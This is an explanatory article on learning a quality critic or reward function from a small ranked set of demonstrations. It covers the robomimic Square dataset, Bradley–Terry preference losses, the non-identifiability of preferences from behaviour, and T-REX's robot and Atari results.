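# Inferring the quality of unlabelled demonstrations from a small ranked set

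## What does it mean to infer the quality of a demonstration?

Learning from demonstrations is a family of methods in machine learning that train a robot or a program on recordings of someone doing a task. The recordings are rarely all good. People slip, hesitate and differ in skill, and a system that treats every recording as a model to follow picks up the slips along with the skill. One remedy is to have a person judge a small number of recordings, train a function on those judgements, and let the function grade the rest. Such a function is a critic of quality. (The "critic" of actor-critic reinforcement learning is something else, an estimate of future reward.)

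A robot dataset from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) makes a convenient running example. Six people used their smartphones to steer a simulated robot arm while watching it on a video stream. In the task called Square, the arm must pick up a square nut and put it on a peg. Each person recorded 50 attempts, 300 in all. The researchers classed two of the operators as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". All 300 attempts succeed, according to the documentation of robomimic, the public release of the data and code, so the classes reflect how well people did the task, not whether they completed it. The better pair needed 185 time steps on average, the okay pair 265 and the worse pair 357.

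In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used the Square data to study the case where only some recordings have labels. They gave their system 150 recordings marked good, okay or bad, 50 of each, and had it find the good ones among the other 150. The labels describe operators rather than single recordings, so a quick, clean attempt by a "worse" operator still counts as bad. The data probably include some attempts like this, since the lengths of the worse pair's recordings have a standard deviation of 150 steps.

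### The basic terms

A state describes the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm, the gripper and the nut. An action is the command that the operator or the program gives in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A demonstration is a recorded attempt, so it is also a trajectory. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

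Each step of a trajectory has a reward, a number that measures how desirable the step is. The return of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Often the sum is discounted, meaning that the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1, so that later rewards matter less.

A demonstration's quality is how good it is by the standard of whoever ranks it, which may differ from its return. For algorithms that need a reward, Mandlekar and colleagues used the simplest one available, 1 when the nut is on the peg and 0 before that. Without discounting, all 300 recordings have the same return, although anyone watching would prefer some to others. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an attempt that finishes at step 185 has a return of about 0.16, and one that finishes at step 357 has a return of about 0.03. The return now depends on speed, but a clumsy grasp that doesn't delay the finish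 still has no effect on it.

The ranker and the demonstrator can be different people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

### Why copying flawed behaviour keeps the flaws

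Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. In its basic form it looks for the policy π that minimises the average squared distance between its own action and the recorded one:

minimise the average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over all recorded pairs (s, a)

Every recorded step has the same weight in this average. A fumbled grasp is as much a target as a clean one.

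Mandlekar and colleagues cloned policies from 100 recordings of each class in the Square data and averaged the best success rates from three training runs. Policies trained on recordings from better, okay and worse operators solved the task in 58.7%, 27.3% and 22.0% of trials. Adding the 100 worse recordings to the 100 better ones lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of a variant with a recurrent network, which takes earlier steps into account, from 66.0% to 73.3%. So the worse recordings contain something useful for at least some learners, and a critic used only to remove those recordings may 

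remove useful information too.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, and a policy can then be trained on that reward. Brown's lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, contrast cloning, which answers "How?", with IRL, which answers "Why?". Textbook IRL assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy and searches for a reward function under which that policy is optimal.

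That assumption can carry the demonstrator's flaws into the learned reward. If an operator always lets the arm hover above the peg for two seconds because the phone is awkward to hold, a reward function that makes these recordings look near-optimal cannot penalise hovering much, and may well reward it. Training a policy on that reward gives it no incentive to stop hovering. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, describe ordinary IRL as a search for a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations, and their own method, T-REX, as a search for one that "explains" a ranking of them. They grant that maximum-entropy IRL, which allows for some randomness in the demonstrator, copes with limited and occasional lapses. A habit that appears in all the recordings is harder to discount as randomness.

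The same difficulty appears on a much larger scale in value learning, an approach to AI alignment in which an AI system learns what people want instead of being given a hand-written goal. The online series *Value Learning*, by Rohin Shah and others, examines whether the approach is feasible. Its most demanding form is ambitious value learning, which Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, summarises as trying to learn or write down all of human values and then giving them to an AI to maximise. Much of the evidence about what people want comes from what they do, but people make mistakes, and a learner that takes their behaviour at face value will infer that they wanted the mistakes. Judgements about behaviour are a different kind of evidence, because they indicate which attempts came closer to what somebody wanted. A critic of quality relies on such judgements, usually for one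 narrow task.

### The problem stated formally

Call the ranked set D_known. It contains demonstrations τ₁, …, τₙ together with labels of their quality. Call the unlabelled set D_unknown. It contains further demonstrations of the same task. The critic is a function Q that maps a demonstration, or a segment of one, to a real number. The aim is that for any two demonstrations τ and τ′ in D_unknown,

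Q(τ) > Q(τ′) whenever the ranker would place τ above τ′.

The "would" matters because in real use the ranker never looks at these demonstrations. Researchers can check the condition only by collecting labels and hiding them from the critic, as Kuhar and colleagues did. In their version of the problem, the learner also has no access to the environment and receives no reward signal, so it has to infer quality from the labels and recordings alone. Kuhar and colleagues call estimating skill without any labels "inherently ill-posed", and an impossibility result about unlabelled behaviour supports their concern.

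The condition concerns only order, so if Q satisfies it, 10 × Q and Q³ do too. Order alone is enough for some purposes but not others.

Labels come in several forms, which differ considerably in how much effort they take and how much information they contain. A full order places every demonstration above or below every other. With n demonstrations it yields n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 66 for a dozen recordings and 11,175 for 150. A person can order a dozen recordings in an afternoon or less, but it would be unreasonable to ask anyone to order 150, many of them nearly alike.

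Pairwise comparisons require less of the ranker, who watches two recordings or segments and picks the better one. Each judgement yields one comparison. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per pair, with clips one or two seconds long. At that pace, 7,500 comparisons would take about six to ten hours.

Sorting demonstrations into tiers takes even less work. The ranker places each demonstration in one of a few tiers, and any two from different tiers form a comparison. Kuhar and colleagues used 50 good, 50 okay and 50 bad recordings. Each pair of tiers gives 2,500 comparisons, for 7,500 in total. The remaining 3,675 pairs lie within a tier, so the labels don't determine their order.

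The figure of 7,500 pairs overstates the amount of independent data, though, because the pairs all derive from 150 labels. On the Square data, those labels derive in turn from judgements about six operators. If each operator contributes 25 recordings to the ranked set, each is involved in 2,500 of the pairs, so misjudging one operator would affect a third of the training data.

### From comparisons to scores

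Most of this work converts comparisons to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the first version to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it in 1929 for chess. In the original form, every item has a positive "worth", and the probability that a judge picks one item over another is the first item's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. If the worths are 3 and 2, the judge picks the first item with probability 3/5.

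Machine learning normally uses the logistic form, in which the score is the logarithm of the worth. Scores can then be any number, positive or negative, and the probability that the ranker prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp Q(A) / (exp Q(A) + exp Q(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(A) − Q(B)))).

Suppose the critic gives recording A a score of 3 and recording B a score of 2. Since exp 3 is about 20.1 and exp 2 is about 7.4, the probability that the ranker prefers A is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or 0.73. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins.

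Training runs the formula in reverse. The comparisons are known and the scores are not, so the training procedure adjusts the critic until its probabilities fit the choices the ranker made. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to the ranker's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(preferred ≻ other), summed over all comparisons.

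The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the ranker preferred A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the ranker preferred B. A critic that gives both recordings the same score has a loss of 0.69 either way. During training, each pair's effect on the gap between its two scores is proportional to the probability the critic still gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.27 in the example if the ranker preferred A, and 0.02 once the gap reaches 4, so training mostly adjusts the scores of pairs that the critic gets wrong or nearly wrong.

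The model needs a few adjustments for real rankers. Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side and drop pairs that the ranker cannot compare. They also assume a 10% chance that the ranker answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and limits the loss on any comparison to about 3.0. Without this assumption, a single slip on an obvious pair could produce an enormous loss.

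If the critic also serves as a reward model, it scores a segment by summing the rewards it predicts for each step. Christiano and colleagues built their model this way, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still starts from the same probability and loss as the standard framework for learning rewards from preferences.

The model assumes that a single scale lies behind all the choices. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer testing, it usually fits well, and when it fails, one of the items often has a characteristic the others lack. Different judges can also have different scales. In one of Bradley's examples, two tasters compare roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first taster picks diet 1 in one of the ten comparisons that include it, and the second picks it in seven. Their pooled answers show no clear preference among the diets, though each taster seems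 to have had one. The same problem can arise with robot demonstrations. If one ranker values speed and another values gentle handling, a critic trained on both sets of answers learns a compromise that may match neither ranker's preferences.

### What the scores are for

The most common use in robotics is filtering, or training only on the demonstrations that score highest. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same Square recordings, keeps m demonstrations out of N and compares m = 75, 150 and 225 out of 300. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes filtering as discarding a fixed fraction of the demonstrations, those ranked lowest. Filtering needs only the order, and only near the cut-off, because swapping two recordings that are both kept doesn't change the training set. Automatic filtering is in demand because selecting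 robot data is still largely manual and expensive, according to *Quality over Quantity* (2026).

Weighting keeps every demonstration but multiplies its contribution to the cloning loss by a weight that rises with its score. Filtering is the special case where every weight is 1 or 0. A softer weighting suits data like the Square set, where the worse recordings hurt one learner and helped another. However, it makes the size of the gaps between the critic's scores matter, as well as their order. Unless something corrects for the difference, Q and Q³ lead to different policies even though they rank the demonstrations identically.

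The scores can also serve as a reward, as in T-REX, where a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores as high as possible. Only this use aims directly at extrapolation, which means correctly scoring behaviour better than any in the ranked set, so that the policy can surpass the demonstrators. It is also the most demanding use, because the critic has to score single states or steps, including ones that occur in no recording. Errors are more serious too, because a policy will learn to make an odd arm movement if the reward model overrates it, whereas a filter that overrates a Square recording adds a mediocre attempt to the training set, in which the nut did reach the peg. Christiano and colleagues kept asking for new comparisons while the policy trained, and report that this stopped it from exploiting such weaknesses.

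## Why is unlabelled behaviour not enough, and what does a ranking add?

The "worse" pair of operators in the Square recordings took almost twice as long as the "better" pair. A program could find that difference without labels, but it could not determine whether the slow operators were clumsy or were taking care not to scratch the nut, because that depends on what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

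### Planners and rewards

The argument first divides an agent into two parts. The reward function R represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if it produces exactly that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly in every state, so collecting more recordings cannot help.

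Compatibility with a policy does not narrow down the reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Take again the operator who always hovers above the peg for two seconds instead of lowering the nut at once. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for lowering | Reward for hovering | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
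|---|---|---|---|
| The operator is rational and likes hovering | 0 | 1 | Hover |
| The operator is anti-rational and always picks the worse option | 0 | −1 | Lower |
| The operator wants nothing and hovers regardless | 0 | 0 | Either |
| The operator wants to lower the nut, but the awkward phone causes a delay | 1 | 0 | Lower |

The recordings fit all four explanations equally well. Most people would choose the last one because of what they know about phones and people.

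Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other ambiguity disappears if the observer watches a rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in the table is worse because the explanations imply opposite actions but can predict the same operator behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the gap between the return a policy earns and the best return available. Using a theorem by Everitt and others, they show that for any policy the robot adopts, some reward function consistent with the operator's behaviour makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

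One remedy is to assume something about the planner. Most IRL methods assume that people are roughly rational and make random errors, but a habit like the hovering is not random. Researchers can model known biases, such as discounting the future too steeply at first, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a fully accurate model of human behaviour unattainable. They cite experiments by Chan and others in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

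### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the same preference works here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

Any compatible pair yields the policy as soon as one applies the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three explanations in the table come close to that limit, because a few extra lines of code are enough to build each of them from the policy:

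- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- the same pair with both signs reversed;
- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere.

The result holds for any programming language that can express these constructions briefly. Counting running time as well as program length does not remove the problem. Banning the three pairs by name does not help much either, because a new pair can use one of them in half of the states and another in the rest.

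Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these degenerate ones. It has to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers sway what someone will pay, and why they seem to sway the price of chocolate more than that of wine. But if human brains do work by pursuing goals with certain biases, a program that does the same might still be the shortest way to reproduce what people do, despite all this detail.

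Even if that objection succeeds, simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely affects the length of the program. So if the sensible explanation is among the simplest, so is the explanation that the agent is anti-rational and has the opposite reward function.

This ambiguity matters for a robot that maximises an inferred reward, because the robot will act very differently depending on which of two equally predictive explanations it adopts. In physics, a similar ambiguity would do no harm. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data can change the relative probability of the two, but this doesn't matter because both are equally useful for prediction.

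Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about planners or rewards that it cannot get from observation alone. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

### What one comparison rules out

A ranking adds such an assumption, namely that the ranker places better behaviour higher. Suppose a ranker watches two recordings that differ only in the hovering and prefers the one without it. This preference rules out the first and third explanations in the table. The second and fourth remain. They describe the operator's mind differently, but both imply that the robot should lower the nut at once.

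The general effect is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) lists the features of a state, and w lists how much each one counts. The return of a trajectory τ is then w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the total of each feature over the trajectory, discounted if the return is. If the ranker prefers B to A, and preferences follow returns,

w·(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0.

Suppose the features are time, in hundreds of steps, and the number of times the nut knocks against the peg. Recording A takes 200 steps with three knocks, and B takes 300 steps with one. If a ranker prefers B, the weights must satisfy w_time − 2w_knock > 0. If both features are bad, this means a hundred extra steps must be less bad than two knocks.

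The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. For each weight vector inside it, the opposite vector lies outside, so one comparison separates every reward from its negative, except rewards that score the two recordings equally. The comparison also excludes the all-zero reward, because zero is not greater than zero. This helps because, as Brown and colleagues point out in the T-REX paper, the all-zero reward makes any set of unranked demonstrations look optimal.

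A comparison provides no information about features that the two recordings share. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that can cross a rug or go around it. If both paths end at the goal, a preference for going around provides information about the rug but not about the goal. In the same example, a demonstration rules out more rewards than the comparison, provided the demonstrator chose the best of all possible paths. So one comparison is not inherently more informative than one demonstration, but it requires a weaker assumption about the person who supplies it.

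### How far a ranking narrows the reward

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves three results about this narrowing, though it is best known for D-REX, a method that produces rankings without a human ranker. Proposition 1 comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019). NIPS rejected that paper in 2011, and Castro posted it in 2019 after Brown asked how to cite the proposition.

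The proof uses a single choice among actions a, b and c, which lead to three different states. Suppose the true rewards in those states are 1, −100 and 0. An expert takes a. A reward function with the values 1, 0 and 0 also makes a the best action, so it accounts perfectly for the expert's behaviour, yet it treats b and c as equally bad. If something later blocks a, a robot with this reward function has no reason to avoid b. In general terms, there are tasks with a true reward R*, a learned reward R̂ and two inferior policies π₁ and π₂ such that the expert is optimal under both rewards, but

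J(π₁ | R*) ≪ J(π₂ | R*) while J(π₁ | R̂) = J(π₂ | R̂),

where J is the expected return. Requiring the learned reward to respect the ranking of the three policies' trajectories forces J(π₁ | R̂) < J(π₂ | R̂).

That last step is true almost by definition, and the proposition establishes only that such tasks exist. Castro and colleagues add a small experiment in a simulated room of 16 by 16 cells, where even rows are better than odd ones but the optimal policy doesn't reveal this. Their method, which learned from policies in four ranks, recovered the preference for even rows. A standard method that learned from the expert alone did not, and its policies performed at least 20% worse when the researchers measured both against the optimum. However, the researchers had designed the lower-ranked policies to differ in which rows they used, so the ranking contained exactly the information that the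 expert's behaviour lacked.

Proposition 2 compares the ambiguity left by an optimal policy with the ambiguity left by a full ranking. Here ambiguity means the volume of the set of weight vectors that fit the evidence, with the length of w limited so that the volume is finite. Knowing that π* is optimal gives one half-space for each other policy π, namely w·(Φ(π*) − Φ(π)) ≥ 0. A total ranking of all policies includes these constraints and adds one for every other pair. More constraints can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged, so

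G(ranked) ≤ G(π*),

where G is the volume. The ranking has to cover every policy in the class. With ten states and two actions there are already 1,024 deterministic policies. Nothing in the proposition guarantees that a ranking of a dozen poor demonstrations is more informative than one truly optimal policy.

Corollary 1 gives a rate. To remove x% of the ambiguity, according to Brown, Goo and Niekum, it suffices to have

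k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random half-space constraints. For x = 95 this is log₂ 20, or about 4.3, so five comparisons should be enough. The reasoning is that each comparison halves what is left, and after five halvings 1/32 remains, about 3%.

This rate is too optimistic. The first comparison removes half of the weight vectors, but later ones usually remove a smaller share of what is left. Vectors close to the true one rank nearly every pair the same way it does, so few comparisons can eliminate them, and they make up a growing share of those that remain. The proof avoids this by assuming that the wrong vectors are spread evenly over the half-spaces that could remove them. With two features and comparisons drawn equally from all directions, the average share left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1), not 1/2ᵏ. Five comparisons remove about 83% of the ambiguity, and 19 remove 95%. With many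 features the rate gets closer to halving, but independent random comparisons cannot do better than halving on average.

Real rankings fall further short. For each Atari game in the T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 runs. The ranking gives 66 pairs but at most 11 independent constraints, because the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55. For example, adding w·(Φ₂ − Φ₁) > 0 and w·(Φ₃ − Φ₂) > 0 gives w·(Φ₃ − Φ₁) > 0. Tiered rankings also contain redundant comparisons. In Kuhar and colleagues' ranked set of 50 good, 50 okay and 50 bad recordings, all 2,500 comparisons of good with bad recordings follow from comparisons with the okay ones.

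Even those 11 constraints are far from random. The Atari runs came from successive stages in the training of one agent, so many features probably improved together, and comparing the runs can't separate features that always rise and fall together. In the extreme case where recordings differ only in speed, all 11 comparisons give the same half-space and together remove only half of the ambiguity. The redundant pairs add no new constraints, but they help to correct mistakes if a person judges each pair separately.

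*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains that some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited comparisons, because no preference can distinguish two reward functions that order all trajectories identically. The paper proposes treating such ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer in the intended application. For instance, two rewards that rank the demonstrations identically are equally good for filtering. The rewards in the hovering example fail this test when behaviour is the only evidence.

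### Ranking is behaviour too

One objection is that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to button presses as much as to robot control, because a ranker who presses a button is also an agent with a policy. The same labels could come from a sincere ranker with reward R, a contrary ranker with reward −R, or an indifferent ranker who happens to press the same buttons.

The objection is correct, and the formalism of Jeon and colleagues makes it precise. They treat demonstrations and comparisons alike as approximately rational choices from a set of options C, where the probability of choosing option c is

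P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), summed over all c′ in C.

The number β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, the choice model is the Bradley–Terry model. Changing the signs of both β and r leaves every probability the same, so no amount of ranking data can show that β is positive. The learner has to assume it, and the half-space constraints depend on that assumption. A ranking therefore replaces the assumption that people act rationally with the assumption that they judge rationally, which is an improvement only if they judge better than they act.

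There are good reasons to expect that they often do. A ranker chooses between two options, far fewer than a demonstrator has. Even if an operator had only two possible actions at each step, there would be about 5 × 10⁵⁵ ways to perform an attempt of 185 steps, and treating a demonstration as rational assumes that the operator chose well from all of them. The learner is also given the ranker's exact options, but it has to infer which alternatives a demonstrator considered or could carry out.

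Judging a demonstration also takes less physical skill than giving one. Brown, Goo and Niekum mention people who perform a task well but struggle to steer a robot through it, and people who may not be able to perform it to a high standard because of an impairment or a lack of precision. Both groups might still recognise a good attempt. Someone watching the video isn't hampered by the awkward phone that makes an operator hover.

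A ranker can also see how things turned out. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and infer from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call is consistent with both explanations, because a different belief about Bob's cards can offset a different goal. Someone who ranks recordings of finished hands, with all the cards visible, doesn't have to guess what Bob held.

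Human rankings are less accurate than these arguments suggest. Brown and colleagues showed online workers pairs of Atari videos with a short description of each game's goal, and asked which performance was better. They collected six answers per pair, took the most common one, and discarded ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. These labels agreed with the true scores in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, compared with 50% for guessing. T-REX trained on them still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games, so rankers need not be close to perfect. But their errors do need to roughly cancel, because if they make the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind, collecting more pairs will only reinforce that mistake in the critic.

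False beliefs cause mistakes of that kind. In *Data for IRL*, an online summary of a research project, a person takes the long way to a destination because they don't know about a shortcut, and a learner concludes that something about the long route appeals to them. Ranking helps if the ranker knows the area. A ranker who wrongly believes that the shortcut crosses private land will rank it lower every time. If the demonstrator and ranker are the same person, the ranking may well repeat the misunderstanding behind the demonstrations.

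Consequences that the recording doesn't show are even harder to deal with. Suppose one Square operator finishes quickly by forcing the nut down, which wears out the gripper over several weeks. The attempt looks quick and clean on video. The operator might have felt the resistance if the controls transmitted it, and so might know more about this wear than the ranker does. A reckless movement that happens to succeed also looks like skill, and since all 300 Square attempts succeeded, the ranker never sees such a movement fail. Judging is likely to be easier than doing when the recording shows what matters and the ranker understands it. That is more plausible for putting a nut on a peg than for tasks whose results take months to appear.

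## How does T-REX learn a reward function from ranked demonstrations?

The half-spaces in the previous section require a list of the features that matter, which nobody can write for a video game seen as pixels. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) replaces the list with a neural network and fits the network to a ranking of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019 as a way for a learner to outperform its demonstrators without having access to the true reward or asking a person questions during training.

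### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX starts from a set of demonstrations ordered from worst to best. It needs their states, which in a game are the screen images, but not their actions. A network maps each state s to a number r̂(s), and the score of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of r̂(s) over its states. Training fits these sums to the ranking with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The ranking doesn't show how good any single state is, so the network has to infer this from the sums. For each pair, a training step pushes up the score of every state in the better stretch and pushes down the score of every state in the worse one, all with the same strength. The pushes cancel over time for kinds of state that appear equally often on both sides, while kinds that appear mostly in better runs end up with high scores. The reward function therefore rewards whatever distinguishes good runs from bad ones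 in the ranked set, whether or not that is what makes them good.

A dozen runs yield only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. T-REX gets more pairs by comparing short segments of the runs. In the robot experiments, a run lasted 1,000 steps and a segment 50, so each run contained 951 segments and each pair of runs about 900,000 pairs of segments. Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of segments at random. Each segment takes the rank of its run, but some are ranked wrongly because a good run can contain a bad stretch.

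For the robots, T-REX trained five networks on different random pairs, divided each network's output by its standard deviation to put all five on the same scale, and averaged the results. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO then searched for a policy that maximises this average, minus a standard penalty for using large forces at the joints. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

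For Atari games, T-REX used one network and passed its output through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. T-REX also blanked out the score and remaining lives on the screen, because the network could otherwise have based its output on the score instead of the quality of play.

### Later counts as better

For Atari games, T-REX also restricts when segments can start. It first draws a segment from the worse run, then draws one of equal length from the better run, starting at the same time step or later.

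In Breakout, for example, the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball. Without the rule, T-REX might compare the opening of a good run, when the wall is intact, with a late stage of a poor run, when half of it is gone. The label would rank the intact wall higher. The rule prevents such pairs and also encourages reward functions that rise as the player makes progress. Brown and colleagues found that the rule worked better than drawing segments without it.

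T-REX's rule for pairing segments assumes that players make progress over time. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPLASH!* that the earliest segments act as a lower bound on reward, because they are the better half of a pair only when the worse half is just as early. The assumption suits games in which the player can only advance, but not contests with an opponent, where a losing player is worse off than at the start. In a simulated game of capture-the-flag between teams of boats, D-REX, which uses the same rule, learned a noisy reward that did not clearly follow gains and losses. Crowley and colleagues instead compared whole games and trained the reward to score the final state of a lost game below the opening state. Their reward followed both teams' captures.

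Because the two segments have equal length, adding a constant to the score of every state doesn't change the loss. Adding 5, for example, adds 250 to the sum of any 50-step segment, so the gap between two segments stays the same. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether an average step is worth +1 or −1. This matters in a game that ends when the player dies, because positive rewards encourage survival, while negative ones can make a quick death the best policy. In the Atari experiments, the sigmoid makes the reward for every step positive, so T-REX rewards survival to some extent regardless of the ranking.

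### The robot experiments

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each robot's task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To get demonstrations of varied quality, the researchers trained an agent on the true reward, saved its policy at regular intervals and recorded a run from each saved policy. They ranked the runs by true return and gave T-REX only the worst ones, in stages that included progressively better runs.

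T-REX used the nine worst HalfCheetah runs, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, to produce a policy that covered 46.9. With the 24 worst runs, the best of which covered 89.9, its policy covered 143.4. An agent trained on the true reward covered 199.1. The robot crawled in the nine worst runs, and the policy learned from them also crawled, only faster. T-REX produced a near-optimal gait only when the demonstrations were closer to one. In this task, then, T-REX extrapolated by going further in a direction that the demonstrations already indicated.

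Hopper beat its best demonstration in all three stages. Ant also did in the first stage, but in the second it covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration. The learned reward for Ant correlated less well with the true one.

The researchers also tried ranking the runs by when the learning agent produced them, with later runs placed higher. This takes no human judgement, only the assumption that the agent improved with practice. The results were similar on most stages. HalfCheetah covered 154.7 in its third stage, slightly more than with the true ranking, but Hopper covered 11.2 instead of 15.8. The assumption is safer for a program in training than for people. An operator recording 50 attempts at the Square task may improve but may also get tired, and recording times can't show which of two operators is better.

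The test of wrong rankings used the nine runs from Hopper's first stage and repeatedly swapped neighbours in their order. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were wrong, or about five of the 36 pairs that nine runs make. Swapping neighbours mostly misorders runs of similar quality, which is probably the least harmful kind of mistake.

### The Atari experiments

Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on the 12 Atari runs per game, ranked by score, and then again on crowd workers' comparisons of the same runs. The last column of the table comes from a later test in which Brown, Goo and Niekum used a nearly identical set-up to train an agent on a reward of +1 for every time step.

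| Game | Best ranked run | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd labels | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 624 |

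With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. It also beat two leading imitation methods of the time in seven games. The scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best average from three training runs. Someone without access to the true score would not know which of the three policies to keep.

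The last column is a reason for more caution. A reward of +1 per step uses no information from the ranking, yet agents trained on it beat the best ranked run in five of the seven games where T-REX succeeded, and outscored T-REX in Beam Rider. The clearest evidence that the ranking mattered comes from Enduro and Seaquest. An agent can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing, and agents trained on the constant reward scored 0 and 1. T-REX's large lead in Breakout is also hard to attribute to survival alone.

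This helps explain the crowd results. The accuracy range given earlier, 63% to 88%, leaves out Enduro, where the labels were 58.6% accurate, according to the T-REX paper's appendix, and the policy scored almost nothing. The Beam Rider labels were only 63% accurate, but the policy did as well as with the true ranking, probably because survival contributes a lot to the score in that game. The Pong labels were nearly 80% accurate, but the policy did much worse than the best ranked run. Across games, label accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well the policy would play.

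The same researchers also trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players in five games, ranked by score. T-REX beat the best human run in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball). It did worse than the best human run in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600).

### What went wrong in Pong, Q*bert and Hero

Brown and colleagues examined the learned reward functions by comparing predicted and true returns on runs outside the ranked set, many of them much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward shows every alien destroyed, although no demonstration got that far. The agreement was weaker in Pong, Q*bert and Hero, apparently for different reasons.

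A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the first side to reach 21 wins. The best ranked run scored −6, so every ranked run was a loss. A very weak player loses quickly, while a slightly better one keeps the ball in play longer, so game length was probably a good sign of quality among these runs. Length stops being a good sign once a player is good enough to win quickly. The learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner, and the sigmoid would have strengthened that preference. The resulting policy still lost by two points on average, though this counts as a success in the table because the demonstrations were worse.

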